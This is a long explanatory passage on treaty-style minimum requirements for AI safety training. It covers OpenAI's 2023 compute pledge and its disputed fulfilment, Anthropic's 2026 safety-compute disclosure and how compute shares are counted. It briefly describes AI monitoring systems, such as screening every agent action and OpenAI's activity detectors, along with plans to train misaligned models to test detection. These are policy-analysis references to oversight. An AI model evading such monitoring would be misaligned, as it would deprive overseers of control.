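# Minimum dose requirements for AI safety fine-tuning

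## What safety training is and what a minimum could measure

A minimum dose requirement for AI safety training is a rule that fixes the least amount of safety training, or of safety work more broadly, that a developer must put in, whatever the result. Safety training means any training step meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, follow its developer's rules or avoid harmful actions. In an agreement between states, such a rule might read like this:

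> Each party shall ensure that every developer of advanced AI models on its territory devotes at least X% of its computing power to safety, trains each model on at least Y safety examples, and completes the training stages listed in the annex before release.

The wording is invented, but there are real pledges and proposals with similar percentages. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to one branch of safety research. On the forum LessWrong, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes a 25% minimum that would take effect once models reach a set score on an index of their abilities.

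The clause is meant to address mistrust between governments. Safety training uses chips, staff and time, so a government that requires it of its own companies will want to know that a rival government does the same. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may be unwilling to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to follow, since unilateral limits could put them at a strategic disadvantage. A state that acted alone would weaken its own industry and would not necessarily be safe, because it would still face the hazards of other states' systems.

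A minimum amount is appealing here because two governments only have to agree on how much of something each developer puts in, not on what a safe model is. Some of those amounts also look measurable. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief on how one party might confirm another's claims about AI, observes that even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify, whereas computing power is physical and measurable. It lists computing capacity, data use and compliance with declared protocols among the things a verification system could track, and these match the three parts of the clause fairly well.

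### How a model is made, and where safety training enters

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes AI development as a sequence of stages that often overlap. Developers first collect and clean a very large amount of text, images and other data. In pretraining, the model learns to predict this data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a broad range of information but has had no dedicated training in how to answer users or when to decline their requests.

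Developers can start safety work before they teach a model to follow instructions, by removing material from the training data or adding to it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an arrangement in which countries agree on which knowledge is particularly dangerous and filter it out of the training data. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, cite recent attempts to mix safety data into pretraining. They build a dedicated safety stage into mid-training, a further round of text prediction that some developers run on a smaller, chosen body of data before instruction training. Their data include worked explanations of why a given request is harmless or harmful, along with explanations of ordinary tasks such as mathematics problems.

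Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. One part of it is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on example requests paired with the answers they want. A safety example might pair a request for help stealing someone's login details with a reply that declines and explains how to recover one's own account. A model trained on too many refusals, or badly chosen ones, may also refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

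The other main part is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers or actions and the training process adjusts it towards those that score well. The scores may reflect human preferences or, for mathematics and code, automatic checks of correctness. Developers can train for safety by giving harmful answers low scores and well-judged refusals high ones. A single run can reward both correct code and safe behaviour, and the computing used for safety then can't be cleanly separated from the rest.

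Developers next build a system around the model. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The system may include run-time safeguards, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. These safeguards can stop a bad answer from reaching the user without changing the model. After release, developers often keep fine-tuning the model based on what they learn from its use, so a clause about training "before release" would not cover later rounds.

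According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results show that the model meets their specifications, so test results already determine when they stop. A minimum dose would require a developer to continue to Y examples even if the model tested well after half that number.

### Three things that go by the name of safety compute

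"Compute" means computing power, and people use "safety compute" for at least three different things. Depending on which meaning applies, the X% in the draft clause could be trivial or impossible to meet.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning as a whole at typically less than 1% of the computing power of pretraining. Suppose, for illustration, that pretraining takes 10 million GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one AI chip running for one hour. If fine-tuning took the full 1%, or 100,000 GPU-hours, and a tenth of that went on safety examples, safety training would take 10,000 GPU-hours, or 0.1% of pretraining. A developer required to raise safety training to 20% of pretraining would have to multiply it by 200. The 1% figure may be too low for post-training in general, since recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training, and models that reason step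 by step need extra computing during training to learn to do so.

A company's safety research is a different activity from safety training. It produces knowledge about how models come to misbehave, how to detect it and which training methods help. That knowledge may benefit a later model or a competitor's, and may never be applied to the model now on sale. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a single AI company that divides its computing among customers, safety research and capabilities research, which is work that makes models more able. In the starting scenario, safety research gets 5%, capabilities research 50% and customers 45%. Gan also notes that any such division has a weakness, because outsiders struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research and legitimate safety research can make models more able.

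Monitors and classifiers are the third use. A classifier is a program, often a smaller AI model, that sorts requests or answers into acceptable and unacceptable. The computing it needs depends largely on how many people use the product and how closely the company monitors them. A company could double that computing by gaining customers, without changing its training.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every workload in GPU-hours and publish the totals. In its example disclosure, safeguard classifiers take 4% of computing, research and development with minimal effect on capabilities takes another 4%, and capabilities research and development takes 64%. Customers and idle chips account for the rest. A company with these accounts could truthfully report its safety share as 4% or 8%, depending on whether it counts the classifiers.

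That disclosure does not separately report the safety part of a model's own training. Dean and Larsen count any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, so a training run that teaches both coding and refusal would fall under the 64%. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) suggests a different breakdown, in which companies report quarterly computing spend on pretraining, mid-training, post-training, safety work and inference (running finished models). Safety fine-tuning could plausibly go under post-training or safety work, so an agreement using these categories would have to specify which.

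The three measures in the draft clause therefore cover different ground:

| Measure | Safety part of one model's training | Company's safety research | Monitors and classifiers after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute share | Only if the total is that model's training | Yes, if the total is the company's whole computing use | Only if the definition includes them |
| Data volume | Yes | No | No |
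| Required stages | Yes | No | Only if the list extends to running the product |

Most of the discussion of compute shares concerns whole companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a forecasting group's plan for slowing AI development, would cut the computing that companies use to develop new models and let them use the freed computing to serve customers or do safety research. A company could fully comply with a rule of that type without giving its next model any safety training. The amount of computing in a fixed share also changes with the company's total. In Gan's scenario, that total doubles every six months, so a constant 5% share provides twice as much computing after half a year. A pledge of a fixed amount, or of a percentage of what the company owned on a certain day, would not grow in this way.

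Data volume relates more directly to the model, but it needs a unit. In one project, Zhao and colleagues drew on a pool of 185,000 prompts and trained on about 200 million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Both figures include ordinary tasks as well as safety ones, so a treaty would have to specify whether to count all the data or only the part about harmful requests. Counting safety examples would also miss filtering, since a developer who removes a million dangerous documents from the pretraining data has done safety work without adding any examples.

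A list of required stages needs no unit of measurement, because the developer either completed a stage or did not. But a very small fine-tuning run would satisfy the list as well as a very large one, unless the annex also specified amounts.

### Inputs, outcomes and the dose-response curve

All three are input measures, which describe how much effort goes into training. Outcome measures describe how the finished model behaves. A common one is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test set that get a harmful answer from the model. Another is the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

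The input rules in most current proposals set a ceiling, whereas a minimum dose sets a floor. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, distinguishes restrictions on the inputs to AI research, such as a cap on computing, from safeguards, which are targeted measures that make development safer. A minimum dose combines the two by regulating how much of an input goes into a safeguard.

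Input measures provide information that behaviour alone may not. Baker and colleagues give the example of a model that people can easily misuse. Its safeguards may have been inadequate from the start, or someone may have removed them by further fine-tuning, and telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how the model was developed. The difference matters for a treaty because inadequate safeguards suggest poor technique, while their removal may suggest bad faith.

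Whether a minimum amount of safety training achieves anything depends on how the amount of training affects a model's behaviour. A dose-response curve, a term from medicine, is the measured relation between the amount of an input and the size of its effect. To draw one for safety training, researchers train several copies of the same base model, varying only the amount of safety data, and give them all the same tests. Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment of this type, varying the proportion of safety data in supervised fine-tuning.

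Let *d* be the dose and *H*(*d*) the attack success rate after that dose. If the parties will tolerate a rate no higher than *h*, they want a minimum *d\** such that *H*(*d*) ≤ *h* whenever *d* ≥ *d\**. If the curve drops steeply and then flattens, the minimum naturally belongs at the bend, because training beyond it is mostly wasted effort. If the curve slopes down evenly, no dose stands out and the parties have to negotiate the number. They also need a second curve, for over-refusal, because a dose high enough to keep the attack success rate within *h* might make the model useless for ordinary work.

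The requirement that *d\** hold for every developer is harder to meet, because *H* depends on the base model and the quality of the data as well as the dose. A treaty would have to set one number for companies whose models and data differ. If dose is measured by counting examples, a thousand varied, carefully written examples are the same dose as a thousand near-copies of one refusal.

### What a usable measure has to do

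Each measure must pass three tests before a state could sensibly put it in a treaty. The first is a definition precise enough that two honest accountants with the same records would reach the same number. For a compute share, the definition must set out what counts as safety and what the total includes. For data, it must specify the unit and how to treat mixed material. For stages, it must state what a developer has to do before a stage counts as complete.

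The measure also has to predict safety. Models that receive more of the input should behave better, and this should hold reliably enough across different models for a minimum to be meaningful. A measure can be counted exactly and still fail to predict safety. Baker and colleagues distinguish this requirement from compliance. A state might verify beyond doubt that a developer obeyed a technical rule and still need a separate analysis to learn whether the rule addresses the original concern.

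Finally, another country must be able to check the number from outside. This is difficult because the evidence lies in training data, code and computing records that companies treat as trade secrets and governments increasingly treat as matters of national security. A foreign inspector has to reach the same number that the developer's engineers can count directly from their files, but without reading those files, through audits, hardware records or employees' accounts.

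## OpenAI's 20% pledge and what companies have disclosed since

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI made the best-known promise so far to set computing power aside for safety. The promise was voluntary and bound only one company, but it specified a percentage, a total and a period, which are the main parts of the compute clause in a treaty. It is also the nearest thing to a trial run of such a clause, because people who worked near the project later described what became of the promise.

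OpenAI announced a new team for "superintelligence alignment" in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The team would research how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead it. OpenAI wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

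The team's plan required a lot of computing. The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on a very large scale. Along the way, it would use AI systems to help judge other AI systems, search automatically for bad behaviour, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. OpenAI wrote that this safety research came on top of its existing work to make current models such as ChatGPT safer, so the pledge required no extra safety training of any model on sale.

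The words "to date" limited the promise to computing that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but people soon stopped mentioning them. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reported that Leike himself tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20% of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include chips bought in 2026. Others thought "secured" covered capacity OpenAI had already reserved for later years, in which case 20% of it might come close to 20% of everything the company expected to have.

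### Refused requests and the end of the team

Less than a year later, the team no longer existed. About six people familiar with its work told *Fortune* magazine that OpenAI never gave the team anything close to 20% of the computing power the company had secured as of July 2023 (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The team got far less, through the company's ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

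Between budget rounds, OpenAI's researchers could ask for extra chips, known inside the company as "flex" compute. According to Kahn's sources, senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. The team still completed some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a less powerful model to control a more powerful one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

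The sources disagreed about when the shortages started. Five said they got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never came back to work. Without him, they said, nobody on the team had enough standing in the company to win an argument about chips. Another source said the shortages went back to the team's earliest days. The pledge depended heavily on Sutskever's influence if the five are right, but it may never have been included in the budget at all if the other source is. In both accounts, the team had to compete each quarter for computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised it over four years.

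Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike announced his resignation two days after Sutskever left. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then told the remaining members of the team, which had numbered about 25, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, publicly thanked Leike and described an approach that relied more on rigorously testing models under development and less on theoretical work about future models.

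Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back vested equity from former employees who criticised it, although Altman said it had never done so and was changing the paperwork. Anonymous testimony is hard to check, but Leike confirmed the shortage of computing power under his own name. The evidence that the team got much less than 20% is fairly strong. However, Kahn's article contains no computing records, so there is almost no evidence of how much the team did get.

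### OpenAI's later account of the pledge

OpenAI has not conceded that it broke its promise. In the summer of 2024 a group of US senators asked whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. The senators, too, left out the pledge's words "to date". OpenAI replied by letter that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not a specific team, and that it was still upholding the commitment. Altman made the same point on X.

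The letter restated the pledge in terms that differ from the original in several places:

| | Announcement of July 2023 | Letter to senators, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 20% | At least 20% |
| Total | Computing secured by July 2023 | Computing OpenAI "had secured" |
| Period | Four years | A "multi-year period" |
| Purpose | Superintelligence alignment | AI safety |
| Who does the work | The new team as the main research bet, with many teams contributing | Safety efforts across the company |

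Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety practices, accused OpenAI of redefining the pledge. The announcement introduced a team, named its leaders and pledged the 20% to "this effort", and as far as he knew, everyone, including people at OpenAI, had understood the computing power to be for that team. He later narrowed his objection, writing that the promise had been for superintelligence alignment and not strictly for the Superalignment team, but that OpenAI had violated its spirit by denying the team computing power and giving it no plan for when it would get any.

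The original text of the pledge partly supports OpenAI on who was to receive the computing power. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it expected "many teams to contribute", from developing new methods to putting them into use, so the Superalignment team had no exclusive claim to the 20%.

The change of purpose is harder to defend. In the same announcement, OpenAI distinguished the new work from its existing work on the safety of current models, misuse, disinformation and bias. "AI safety" in the 2024 letter would naturally cover all of those. If they count, OpenAI could have met part of its target with work already under way before the pledge. A treaty that required 20% for "safety" without further specification would let every developer do the same by relabelling existing work.

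### What 20% could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said that there were never clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The team did not know whether it meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or some uneven schedule, perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. (Those small percentages were the source's example of a possible schedule, not an estimate of what the team received.)

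The pledge is ambiguous because chips are a stock, while research uses them over time. If OpenAI had given its safety researchers a fifth of its July 2023 chips for four years, they would have had 20% of the original capacity each year. A company could instead set aside a fifth of the chip time its 2023 stock provides in one year and spread that over four years, which would give researchers 5% of the original capacity each year. Under either arrangement, the company could say that it had dedicated 20% of the compute it had secured.

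Growth makes the difference much larger. Let *C* be the computing that the company uses in the first year, and assume for illustration that it all comes from the 2023 stock and that the yearly amount triples. The company then uses *C*, 3*C*, 9*C* and 27*C*, or 40*C* over the four years. The table gives the share of the company's actual computing that safety would receive under each interpretation:

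| Interpretation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of *C* each year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5% of *C* each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1% of *C* for three years, then 17% of *C* | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% of each year's actual computing | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The percentages in the last column are shares of the four-year total, 40*C*. Using 20% of *C* each year comes to 0.8*C*, or 2% of the total, and using 5% of *C* each year comes to 0.2*C*, or 0.5%. A fifth of each year's actual computing would come to 8*C*, 40 times as much as the 5% schedule. Many people seem to have understood the pledge in July 2023 as a fifth of each year's computing, but the phrase "to date" rules out that reading unless "secured" includes capacity for future years.

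Tripling is an assumption, but it is close to the growth OpenAI reported for one recent year. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said its computing capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, according to Investor.bg's *Приходите на OpenAI са надхвърлили 20 млрд. долара през 2025 г*, a Bulgarian news report that cites Reuters. That is a 3.2-fold increase in electrical power, but newer chips usually do more computing per watt, so the computing itself probably grew faster.

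Safety's share of computing also falls below 20% at other growth rates. If computing doubles each year, the four-year total is 15*C*, and giving safety 20% of *C* each year comes to 5.3% of that total. If computing quadruples each year, as in Gan's model, the total is 85*C* and the share falls to 0.9%. Safety would get the full 20% only if the company's yearly computing stopped growing.

The open schedule also makes it very hard to show a breach. The four years run from July 2023 to July 2027. Under the uneven schedule in the table, OpenAI could have given the work 1% of *C* in the first year, closed the team, and still claimed to be on course. Kahn's reporting shows that the team never had anything like a fifth of the 2023 computing, but this doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise allowed nearly all of the computing to come in the last year. A treaty could avoid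 this problem by setting a separate minimum for each quarter or year.

OpenAI named nobody to check the pledge and did not commit to publishing accounts or allowing an audit. The announcement set no penalty for falling short. Outsiders learned about the shortage from Leike's posts on X and from people who talked to a journalist, some of whom risked losing their equity. An interested foreign government would have had to rely on the same sources. Full access to the records would not have settled whether OpenAI kept the pledge, because one honest accountant could have certified compliance at 2% of the company's computing over four years and another at 0.5%.

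### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic has published measurements of how it allocates its computing, without promising any particular share. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company posted on 17 September 2026, also covers how much of its research AI performs and how well people oversee the actions of AI agents. The post appeared days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate on slowing down. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic described its methods so that other developers could take the same measurements, and that it included computing partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

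About 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research and development in a sample week in July went to safety work, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. *אנתרופיק מציגה*, in the Israeli newspaper Globes, gives the sample dates as 13 to 20 July.

Anthropic's 6% is a share of its research and development computing, so the share of the whole company's computing would be smaller. If Anthropic split its computing between research and customers as in Gan's starting scenario, that 6% would be 3.3% of the company's total. Safety research gets 5% of the company's total in Gan's scenario, which is 9% of research computing, or 1.5 times the share Anthropic reported. Dean and Larsen's example disclosure is much closer to Anthropic's figure, since its 4% for research with minimal effect on capabilities is 5.9% of all research computing.

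Soni reports that Anthropic counted computing as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, and called its figures conservative for that reason. How conservative they are depends on how much of this mixed work there was. If it took 5% of research computing, a company that counted it as safety would report 11% instead of 6% from the same logs. Dean and Larsen's rule is stricter than Anthropic's and could give less than 6%, because they count any work that improves capabilities as capability work. Readers would need to know which rule each company used before comparing their shares.

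A single week is a short sample for an activity as uneven as AI research. If safety researchers use 6 units of computing every week and everyone else in research uses 94, the safety share is 6%. In a week when the company adds a training run of 100 units, that share drops to 3%, even though safety researchers use as much computing as before. A company that could choose its reporting week could pick one without a large training run. There is no sign that Anthropic did so, but an agreement would need averages over much longer periods.

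Measuring computing also undercounts safety research that depends more on human expertise than on chips. Anthropic itself calls it an imperfect measure of investment in safety for this reason, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Ten researchers who spend a month reading a model's answers might use hardly any computing. A minimum share of computing for safety would give a company a reason to move them to experiments that use more chips, even where the reading was more useful.

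News reports disagree about what a second figure in the disclosure, 12%, measures. Soni, Business Today and Globes say it is the safety share within the research that AI carries out or leads. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, published more than a month later, says it is the share of all research computing that went to AI-driven work, which would not measure safety work. The three earlier reports are more likely to be right. Their account also fits Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, which gives a range of 6 to 12% for safety depending on the type of research. But news outlets often draw on one another, so their agreement does not prove the account correct.

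If most reports are right, the 6% average conceals a large difference between AI-led work and the rest. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI-led work used a quarter of Anthropic's research computing. With a safety share of 12%, that quarter would contribute 3 of the 6 percentage points. The remaining three quarters would have to contribute the other 3, so their safety share would be only 4%. This calculation isn't possible under the EconoTimes account.

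Ghaffary writes that the computing went to safety monitoring, while the other reports refer to safety work or just safety. The difference matters because Anthropic does a great deal of monitoring. Soni reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that the company screened every action before an agent could carry it out. If the computing for that screening counted as safety, the safety share could rise just because each agent needed closer monitoring, without any more research on how to make models safe.

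Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations monitor figures such as these, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. In an early example of outside access, METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which is a different question from the size of the safety share. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

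METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made these cuts, and it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Readers who trust METR learn something from those conclusions, but a rival government would have to accept them without seeing the evidence. The information Anthropic removed is also the kind that government's own developers would most want.

### Figures from other companies

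OpenAI published another 20% figure in August 2026, unrelated to its pledge. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports it as the extra compute needed for a new system that monitors the company's models. According to the technology site Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*, detectors that need little compute follow a model's internal activity token by token and pass suspicious cases to specialised AI agents, which become more powerful at each step. OpenAI requires this monitoring during reinforcement learning and tests with tools for its most capable models, and whenever it runs the model Astra.

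The 20% is measured against the computing used by the monitored workloads, and it varies a good deal with the type of work. If a company uses 10 million GPU-hours, 1 million of them for monitored work, monitoring adds 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 2% of the new total. Even if the company monitored everything it ran, the share would be 20 parts in 120, just under 17%. Xataka warns its readers that OpenAI does not devote 20% of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment, but the article's headline refers to companies that already dedicate 20% of their resources to it.

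Three published percentages from two companies therefore describe three different things:

| Figure | What counts as safety | Share of what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge, 20% | Work on superintelligence alignment | Computing secured by July 2023 | Four years, to July 2027 |
| Anthropic's disclosure, about 6% | Safety work, without work that serves capability equally | Computing for AI research and development | 13 to 20 July 2026 |
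| OpenAI's monitoring cost, about 20% | Watching models as they run | Added to the computing of the monitored work | From August 2026 |

No safety share comparable with Anthropic's seems to be public for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or the Chinese developers, though a figure deep in a technical report would be easy to miss. The day before Anthropic's post, as Soni notes, OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and it released six. Those reports describe what the models did, and a reader cannot infer from them how much safety work went into the models.

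Without figures on computing use, outsiders can count how many of a company's publications concern safety. Anyone can repeat the count because the titles are public. But a company may do safety work that it never publishes, and a paper that took a week counts the same as one that took a thousand chips and half a year. The share of publications about safety can also fall while safety teams are as busy as before, for example if the company starts to publish more about its coding products.

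## How a safety compute share is counted

Two companies that use their chips in exactly the same way can publish very different safety shares, because the share depends on a series of accounting choices. The formula is short. For each type of chip, let *s* be the GPU-hours spent on safety, *t* the GPU-hours in the total, and *w* a weight for how much computing that chip does in an hour:

> safety compute share = sum of (*w* × *s*) over all chip types ÷ sum of (*w* × *t*) over all chip types

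For a company with only one type of chip, the weights cancel out and the share is simply safety GPU-hours divided by total GPU-hours.

### What belongs in the total

A company's safety share can be calculated from all its computing or only its research computing. Suppose two companies each use 10 units of computing for safety and 90 for other research, and one uses another 100 to serve customers. Both have a safety share of 10% if only research counts. If all computing counts, the share of the company with customers drops to 5%, even though its research is the same. A minimum based on all computing gets harder to meet as a product becomes more popular. A minimum based on research avoids this, but a company can meet it by cutting its other research without doing any more safety work.

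Idle chips raise a smaller version of the same problem. Counting them lowers the reported safety share of a company that has just installed thousands of new chips until it switches them on, but excluding them means someone has to decide which chips were idle. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had to account for the gap between capacity and use when it estimated the computing that a US government pilot programme offered to researchers. The pool was equivalent to about 5,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, but most of it was not available all year round. After allowing for that, CSET put the total at just under ten days of the full pool running at top speed.

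Rented chips should count towards the company that uses them. If they counted towards their owner, a developer that rents most of its computing from cloud companies would have almost no total, and the cloud companies would have to account for research they know little about. Dean and Larsen therefore ask each company to log all the computing it uses. For a treaty, the location of the chips also matters, because a state that counted only chips on its own territory would let a developer report a very high safety share by doing safety research at home and capabilities research abroad.

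Companies can also move work outside their accounts. AI Futures Project describes a developer that has another company generate training data with AI and send it back. If a developer spends 4 of its 100 units on safety and passes 20 units of other research to a contractor, its safety share rises from 4% to 5%. AI Futures Project suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside. Its proposal would also let them meet a safety minimum by donating computing to independent safety nonprofits, so the formula would need to include some computing hours that the company's own staff never use.

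### The reporting period and the conversion between chips

Dean and Larsen suggest, as one possibility, a disclosure every two weeks that covers the compute used in that period. A share measured over a short period shows sudden changes, but it also swings with every large training run. Over longer periods, a fixed amount of safety compute becomes a smaller share as total compute grows, which could happen under OpenAI's pledge.

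An agreement would also have to specify how to combine shares from several periods. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing in the first half of the year and 300 in the second, and its safety share falls from 20% to 5%. The average of the two shares is 12.5%. Dividing the year's safety computing by its total computing gives 35 out of 400, or 8.75%. The second method weights every GPU-hour equally, and a company that starts the year with a high share would do better under the first.

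The weights matter because companies own several generations of chips. Suppose a newer chip does three times as much computing per hour as an H100, and a company uses 800,000 hours on newer chips and 200,000 on H100s. Its safety researchers get 100,000 of those hours, all on H100s. Without weights, their share is 10%. If an H100 hour counts as 1 and a newer chip's hour counts as 3, their share is 100,000 out of 2.6 million weighted hours, or 3.8%. If the agreement were written only in terms of GPU-hours, a company that gave its safety teams the old chips could truthfully report the higher number.

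Analysts often convert compute from different chips into H100-equivalents, which Dean and Larsen suggest as a possible unit. No single conversion is correct, because the ratio depends on how speed is measured and what the chip is used for. CSET based its estimate on the parts of the chip designed for AI arithmetic, and another measure of speed would have given a different number of H100s. A chip with fast memory may be worth two H100s for running a model but only one and a half for training one. Dean and Larsen want each company to publish its conversion ratios, which would let readers recalculate the share with their own ratios. For a treaty, the simplest solution is probably one agreed table of ratios, updated as new chips appear.

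### From the log to a published figure

Dean and Larsen set out their procedure in November 2026 as part of a plan for slowing AI development. They published it quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail". Still, their procedure is the most concrete method so far for producing the numbers needed to calculate a compute share.

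A company first builds a database with an entry for every workload, meaning every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time window and who started the job. The rest depends on the kind of workload:

| Workload | What else the company records |
|---|---|
| Research and development | The code and datasets, any jobs or AI agents the workload started, and the agent that started it |
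| Running models for customers | The model, the amount of text processed, the transcript where the company may keep it, and whether the text feeds into training |
| Running models inside the company | The same, plus a link to any research jobs that the model launched |
| Monitoring | The model, the amount of text, the transcript where the company may keep it, and a link to the workloads it watches |

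Entries are linked because AI agents now start much of the work themselves. A researcher may ask an agent to improve a training method, and the agent may launch fifty experiments overnight. The links let a reviewer trace each experiment back to the original request and see what it was for. Transcripts are missing where customers have paid for the company to keep no record of their text.

Many large companies already track computing by project, according to CSET, and the big cloud providers give their users tools for it. But there is no common standard. CSET argues for one partly so that readers can compare the main lines in different organisations' computing accounts, as they do with financial accounts.

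In the second step, the company converts its GPU-hours into a single unit and sorts the workloads into capabilities and non-capabilities, using both AI classification and human judgement. Capabilities computing is any computing that improves capabilities. The main examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models in support of any of these. The company then estimates its idle computing, which includes spare chips kept ready to replace broken ones, time lost to faults, and new racks not yet in use.

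Finally, the company publishes the percentages, its methods, the discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve and an estimated error rate. It also describes perhaps 30 of its non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to their computing, so that readers can judge whether the label fits. With 30 independent draws, a project that used a tenth of the non-capabilities computing would appear at least once 96% of the time, and one that used a hundredth would appear 26% of the time. The sample is therefore likely to include a large mislabelled project but to miss small ones unless there are many of them.

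Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel with penalties for false reports. They would start with the safety frameworks that large developers must publish under the California law SB 53, and move to financial disclosures or direct regulation when possible. An outside auditor would check the result.

### One disclosure and several safety shares

Here are all the lines of Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, which does not describe any real company.

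| Use of computing | Share of all computing |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

One caption in Dean and Larsen's text treats the 2% as part of the 19%, but the shares add up to 100% only if the 2% is separate. Elsewhere they put capabilities at 66%, which suggests that they add the 2% to capabilities research, presumably because a model can learn from its conversations with customers, so compute used to serve a customer today may improve the next model.

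The disclosure has no line for safety. The nearest thing is "other research", which Dean and Larsen define as research with minimal effect on capabilities. If all of it counts as safety, the same disclosure gives these shares:

| What counts as safety | Total | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other research | All computing | 4 ÷ 100 | 4% |
| Other research | Computing in use | 4 ÷ 93 | 4.3% |
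| Other research | All research | 4 ÷ 68 | 5.9% |
| Other research and classifiers | All computing | 8 ÷ 100 | 8% |
| Other research and classifiers | All research and classifiers | 8 ÷ 72 | 11.1% |

A company could meet a 10% minimum or miss it by more than half, depending on which row is used. Idle chips make very little difference here. But if the company ran trivial experiments on all its spare chips and labelled them safety work, safety's share of all its computing would rise from 4% to 11% without affecting other work. Under a minimum measured only in GPU-hours, those experiments would count the same as useful ones.

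Whether the safety share is measured against all computing or only research matters most when a company changes course. Dean and Larsen also show what the disclosure might look like after a deliberate slowdown, with 51% of computing for customers, 19% for capabilities research and 11% for other research. The safety share rises from 4% to 11% of all computing, and from 5.9% to 37% of research. Part of the increase in the research figure comes from the cut in capabilities research. If the company had made the same cut and left other research at 4%, the safety share of research would still have nearly tripled, to 17%.

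Counting research as safety because it has little effect on capabilities is also generous, since such research can, for instance, make a product easier to use without making anything safer. But this way of counting is also very strict, because it leaves out all safety work that improves capabilities.

### Work that serves both safety and capability

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clearest case of a single training run that makes a model both safer and more useful. People choose between pairs of the model's answers, and they tend to prefer answers that are harmless, correct, clear and useful.

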